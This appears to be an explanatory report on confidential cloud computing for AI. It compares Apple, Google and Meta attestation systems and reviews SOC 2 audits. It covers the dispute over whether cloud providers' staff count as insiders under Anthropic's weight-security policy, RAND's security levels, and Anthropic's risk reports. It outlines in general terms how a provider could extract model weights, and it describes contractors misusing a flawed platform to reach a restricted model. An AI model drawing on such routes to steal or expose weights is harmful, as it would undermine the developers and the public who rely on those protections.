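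Meta's Private Processing summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests replies or edits. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets out requirements much like Apple's. Meta gave two jobs to other companies, which makes it harder for Meta to cheat. According to NCC Group, Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software, and Fastly runs the relay that hides users' IP addresses.

Before launch, Meta also commissioned reviews from two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on its review, mostly reading source code, and cautioned that no such review could be exhaustive. The two reviews found 49 issues in all, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

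Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rated eight of its 28 issues as high severity. Some of them show how a valid attestation can mislead. For example, the servers read certain settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load spying code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The attestations also lacked proof that they were recent, so someone who broke into a server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate it.

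According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. Outsiders still can't fully reproduce the software from its source.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server | The user's device | Google's own systems | The WhatsApp app |
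| Who keeps the software log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can inspect | All the programs, but only some source code | Fingerprints and some open-source code | Part of the system; full reproducibility is unfinished |
| Outside review | EY, on preparing servers; independent researchers | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |
| Status in late 2026 | In use; expanding to Google Cloud | In use; further checks promised | In use; eight minor issues left open |

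Apple's system is the easiest for an independent researcher to examine, because no one needs Apple's permission to start. Meta's reviewers saw far more source code, but other people have to rely on their reports. Outsiders currently have to take the most on trust with Google's design.

### What a SOC 2 report tests

Most cloud customers never see evidence like this. When they ask a provider for evidence, they usually get a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accounting firm assesses the provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standards, which have one compulsory category, security, and four optional ones: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

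The provider describes its system and lists its controls, such as "we remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours". In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitable on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often a year. To test the rule on departing employees, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and check when each lost access. Customers normally have to agree to keep the report confidential. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version without the detailed tests.

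EY's SOC 3 report on PCC covers how Apple prepared its servers from May 2025 to April 2026, and EY found that the controls were effective. The report is useful because it deals with the hardware, which can't be verified from the public log. But EY did not assess the companies that guard some of the data centers, or the integrity of Apple's AI services. Readers outside a few named groups also have to agree not to rely on the report.

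An audit of this kind is better at finding sloppy habits than rare abuse. Suppose a provider's staff made 10,000 access requests in a year and 10 were improper. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 2.5% chance of picking any of the 10. The chance of detecting the abuse is lower if the improper requests have convincing paperwork, and zero if somebody got in without making a request.

### Ranking the evidence

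The table lists the evidence that a cloud customer might get, from weakest to strongest, on the assumption that the provider may be dishonest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What a dishonest provider could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | A right to compensation | Any access that the customer never discovers |
| Audit report, such as SOC 2 | A check that staff generally follow the rules | Rare abuse, systems left out of the audit, later changes |
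| Commissioned design review | An expert's opinion of whether the design makes sense | Differences between the design and the real system |
| Log written by the provider | Records of particular accesses to the customer's data | Access that the provider doesn't record or is allowed to leave out |
| Attestation | Evidence of which software a machine has loaded | What that software does, if the customer can't inspect it |
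| Attestation with published, reproducible software | A way to find out what the running software does | A well-hidden flaw, or tampering with the hardware |

The order isn't fixed. A log that leaves out the relevant service is weaker evidence than a good design review, and reviews vary a lot. NCC Group (2024) reviewed a Google disk encryption feature using only design documents, and left some details out of the published report at Google's request. Its reviewers on the Meta project read the source code and tested parts of the system. The client paid in both cases, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient, though the published lists of flaws suggest that they don't hold everything back.

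A contract ranks lowest as evidence, but it may deter a provider from cheating more than a log does, because the provider could lose a lot of money.

Published software is weak evidence without attestation, because the servers might run something else. Even with attestation and reproducible builds, somebody has to read the code to check what it does.

The evidence an AI developer can get depends mostly on what it rents. With a managed service such as Bedrock, the developer can get a contract, audit reports and perhaps a design review, but apparently no attestation that it can check for itself. With a protected virtual machine, the developer's own key service can check the attestation, much as an iPhone does before sending an email to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's record of approved machines would be harder to copy, because a developer that rents a few servers may not be able to get the provider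 to identify each one and let an outsider watch it being installed.

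## Whether cloud staff count as insiders: the dispute over Claude's weights

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who heads the organization behind the forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of breaking its own security policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's model Claude in their data centers, and Habryka argued that a senior executive at any of the three could have Claude's weights copied. Two people at Anthropic replied that the policy didn't cover this threat. Whether they were right depends partly on whether a cloud provider's employee counts as an "insider" of the AI developer.

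### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Until 2026, it relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3, for example, applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

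Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed which attackers it meant:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organizations | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using unknown flaws |
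| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |
| Internal employees, apart from the excluded insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders |

Under the policy, a sophisticated insider is someone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. "Sophisticated" therefore describes a person's access, not their skill. All other insiders pose only "basic" risk, which Anthropic promised to reduce with robust controls.

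Anthropic added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote. The company reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to do this through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, than through theft. It also said that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

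The policy also covered rented servers, and Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) required partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, approval of access to model deployments and protection against insider threats. It listed attacks on cloud providers among the threats Anthropic had considered. But the physical attacks it described were office break-ins, device theft and coercion of employees, and it did not mention someone opening a server in a data center.

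### Habryka's argument

Habryka (2025) based his argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams. The policy made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude, so he took the promise to cover them.

Habryka then argued that such a team could succeed. Claude is available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, which suggests its weights are in many ordinary data centers. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or access logs that the provider couldn't alter. An executive could have staff change the logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a different machine. The team would then have as much time with the hardware as it needed, and he thought a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.

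Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised in its policy, though he did not think the company had been especially reckless. He wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world, because companies might race less if competitors could steal the result of a $100 billion training run. He hoped that if people stopped relying on policies like Anthropic's, they would push for other ways to govern AI.

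In a postscript, he suggested that Anthropic's new partnership with Microsoft, announced the same day, had made things worse, because he understood that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's. He said he was "really not confident" of this. The 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key is some reason to worry about its identity systems, but it is little evidence about the physical security of its data centers.

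### Who is an insider?

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. When Habryka asked whether this meant the providers could not extract the weights even with an executive's support, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment addressed the concern.

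The two answers are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard didn't cover the attackers Habryka had in mind. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made this argument explicitly. He read "insider" as covering people outside the company who have authorized access, citing a page by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Habryka answered that he had spoken to between five and 15 people about the policy, many with some background in security, and that none outside Anthropic shared this reading. He was 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, though he said he wasn't confident either.

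The policy's wording favors Habryka's reading. Anthropic put its definitions of insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and justified the amendment by citing the small number of *employees* who might steal a model. It dealt with partners' environments separately. A reader of this policy would have had little reason to expect Karnofsky's reading, although it is common in the security industry, where a contractor or supplier with a badge often counts as an insider.

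The two readings also cover very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected it to cover 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the cloud providers had authorized access to the weights, and thought most of the people covered worked at Anthropic.

This exposed a second ambiguity, over what counts as access. Habryka was counting people with access to the machines, which matches the policy's definition, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights. Karnofsky said that even after asking around, he didn't know why the policy was worded as it was. A technician who maintains a GPU server has access to a system that processes weights, but presumably has no permission to read them.

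Karnofsky's narrower test makes Anthropic's defense harder. If only people with permission to access the weights can be sophisticated insiders, most cloud executives and technicians don't qualify, so the amendment doesn't exclude them. They would be either basic insiders or potential members of a corporate espionage team. The policy covered both, so Anthropic would have to show that they couldn't get the weights. Karnofsky guessed that getting the weights would be quite difficult for them, but was not personally confident.

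If the test is instead access to the machines, the exclusion works but becomes very broad. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using their access. If a large share of technical staff could reach the weights, it would be hard to keep out organized criminals, and the policy clearly promised protection against them.

Habryka's first preference was for Anthropic to openly exempt the major cloud providers. Failing that, he suggested using a different word from "insider", or at least defining the word. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point.

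### Could they get the weights?

The discussion mixed up an executive or engineer acting alone with a provider whose leadership has decided to steal the weights, though these two attackers have very different chances of success.

Habryka wrote that data center executives could "just walk up to" the machines and probably log in to accounts on them. Another commenter objected that being near a server doesn't give someone access to its data, and pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which have no operator login. This is a good objection to the claim that an executive could do it alone. The executive would also need accomplices, since physical and administrative access usually belong to different staff.

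The commenter's argument about Nitro is weaker if Amazon itself decides to access the weights, because Amazon controls the software on Nitro servers and the NCC Group review that the commenter cited did not cover physical security. The argument also doesn't apply to Google or Microsoft, which make no such claim about their ordinary hosts.

In an earlier discussion, another participant had objected more broadly that cloud customers routinely have to trust their provider, so providers have many compensating controls, such as monitoring, separation of duties and guarded buildings. The participant argued that Anthropic's critics had not examined any of these controls and so had no basis for calling them inadequate. The participant also believed that Claude ran inside a trusted execution environment, with keys released only when needed, and noted that the same providers handle top-secret government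 data.

One critic replied that the attack was simple, requiring only that an executive decide to take the weights and that someone open a server and read them from memory. The critic had never met a security expert who thought an ordinary data center could withstand this, and offered a bet at two-to-one odds on an independent expert's opinion. The critic also pointed out that Anthropic had co-written a paper on what a provider would need to do to keep weights confidential, which suggested that providers weren't yet doing it.

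That paper is suggestive, but a company can recommend improvements when it already has some of them in place. Nobody outside Anthropic and its providers appears to know whether Claude runs in a trusted execution environment. Anthropic serves Claude partly on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which appear to lack NVIDIA's protections. Amazon's top-secret cloud hosts Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The commercial models run on the ordinary cloud services.

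The critics could not justify the words "almost certainly", so the objection is correct on that point. But Anthropic had promised to make the case that its weights were secure, and no one else in the discussion could describe the controls. On the public evidence, a provider acting as a company could probably extract the weights, but an individual employee would probably find it hard.

### Would they try?

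Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Karnofsky doubted that the companies had teams for stealing from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve a theft unless AI became far more capable.

Habryka compared a theft of weights to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which went on for years despite the legal risk. He thought the scandal would be on roughly the same scale, very serious but not unprecedented.

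In a discussion on Twitter, Max Hodak objected that the risk to Microsoft's market value far exceeded any possible gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which theft might be profitable: 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of being caught is less than 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the theft breaks even when being caught would cost 30% of that value. Volkswagen lost about a third of its market value within days of its emissions scandal. With a loss of that size, the theft would be a slightly bad bet for Microsoft at a 10% chance of being caught and a good one at 5%.

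Hodak answered that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and executives would go to prison, so this was not a business calculation. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its American customers at about zero. Habryka's inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out two deterrents. Executives would bear the risk of prison themselves, while shareholders would get most of the gain. The providers would also lose the trust of their other cloud customers, which is worth far more to them than any one model. In addition, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all agreed to invest in Anthropic, so they would be stealing from a company they partly own.

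No attempt has become public since Habryka made the estimate. That is the most likely result whether the true chance was 6% or close to zero, and a successful theft might have stayed secret. The motive for theft could also grow as models become more valuable. If the chance were 6% every year, the chance of at least one attempt in five years would be 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%.

Karnofsky also said that, at the capability level ASL-3 was meant for, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists or small groups, who would not gain a weapon if Microsoft stole Claude. This is a reasonable argument for leaving providers out of the policy. Habryka agreed that leaving them out could be sensible, but said that Anthropic should have stated the exclusion.

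### RAND's five levels

Many discussions of weight security use the five security levels (SLs) from RAND's 2024 report. Each level is defined by the strongest attack a developer should be able to resist.

| Level | Attackers | Rough upper limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
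| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 excludes those with the most access, so it requires less protection against insiders.

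RAND's report does not settle whether "insider" includes cloud staff. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion searched the report and found that a key goal of SL3 is to reduce "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." means the term could include other people, but the commenter also found that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses insiders. The report also lists vendors as a separate route to the weights.

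Cloud staff are hard to place on RAND's scale of security levels. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could easily pay for an operation the size RAND describes at SL4. But two employees with the right access between them might need much less, since the equipment for the physical attacks of 2025 cost under $1,000. A developer that has secured its own offices and accounts to SL4 could still be exposed to those employees. RAND's advice to keep weights in a trusted execution environment that resists physical attacks addresses this risk more directly than any definition of an insider.

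Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also uses the scale in its Frontier Safety Framework, which as revised in 2025 recommends security of roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Google runs its models mostly in its own data centers, so the people who maintain the servers are its employees and count as insiders on either reading. OpenAI is in a similar position to Anthropic, because it rents computing power from Microsoft and others. When either company makes a promise about insiders, the promise is clear only if the company specifies whose employees it means.

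### The policy after the dispute

Karnofsky said during the exchange that the policy was probably too detailed, because nobody could know in advance which measures would matter most. Three months later, in February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much looser one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer lists the attackers that Anthropic promises to resist. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but says specific measures may change. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

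Those recommendations are stricter. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the second group, it also wants developers to limit what insiders, including the chief executive, can do. It mentions employees and contractors here, but not cloud providers' staff.

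One of the recommendations applies directly to Habryka's scenario. Anthropic writes that companies need not treat each other as threats to their weights if they are subject to a credible safety regime for the whole industry. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build AI models as well as hosting Claude, so under such a regime, which does not exist yet, Anthropic could choose not to defend its weights against them.

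Anthropic is also paying for what it calls "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of protecting models against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had started these projects by April 2026. This research is closer to SL5 than to anything in the ASL-3 standard, but Claude does not yet have the protection it aims to develop.

The rewrite largely ended the argument about whether Anthropic is violating its policy. A commitment to keep protections at about their present strength is much harder to break than a promise to resist corporate espionage teams, especially when outsiders don't know what those protections are.

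### What the risk reports say

Anthropic now describes its security in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The February 2026 report, the first after the dispute, states that ASL-3 protects weights against most non-state attackers, including "corporate espionage actors". It excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as before. The report leaves Habryka's question open because it does not exempt cloud providers, replace the word "insider" or say whether the word includes a provider's staff.

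The report lists ten notable controls. The last column of this table is an inference from how each one works.

| Control | Purpose | Effect on a cloud provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of weights and make it easier to notice | Little, if they copy from the hardware or within the provider's network |
| Second person's approval | Stop one employee or stolen account from reaching the weights | None, if they don't go through Anthropic's approval system |
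| Approved software only | Block malware on employees' devices | None |
| Hardware security keys | Prevent phishing | None, if they don't use Anthropic's accounts |
| Approved devices only | Keep other computers away from the weights | The same |
| Hourly login for privileged accounts | Limit the use of stolen credentials | The same |
| Restrictions on storage locations | Keep weights inside Anthropic's perimeter | Depends on the provider's software, which enforces them |
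| Restrictions on network locations | Make stolen credentials useless elsewhere | Probably the same |
| Separated networks | Stop an intruder moving between systems | Little, if they run the underlying network |
| Central monitoring | Detect unusual activity | Only if the activity appears in logs that Anthropic receives |

These ten measures are sensible against outsiders. For example, if Anthropic limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model over the internet would take more than nine days. But most of the measures apply to Anthropic's own staff, devices and accounts, and a cloud operator with privileged access can bypass such measures. Anthropic does not claim that these ten are its only controls, and the controls it requires of its partners are more relevant here.

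Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, gives the most detailed account of the report's security appendix. The scope still includes corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the excluded attackers.

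Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to become harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven. This resembles part of Habryka's postscript, although the blog's account doesn't name any provider as weaker than the others. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so adding a less secure provider can reduce the security of the whole arrangement to that provider's level. Anthropic adds that theft becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly.

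The August report describes one case of misuse by another company's workers. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They could use that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and says they did not reach any weights. The contractors had much less access than a cloud operator has, but the case shows that a supplier's staff may misuse the access they get.

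The August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which six. In February, it had blacked out details of only one, the rule on a second person's approval. It is reasonable to hide weaknesses from thieves, but readers then can't judge how well the controls work. An outside reviewer could have read the full text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request such a review but had not done so, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's policy requires it to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, so they should know whether any of the six caveats concerns the staff of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
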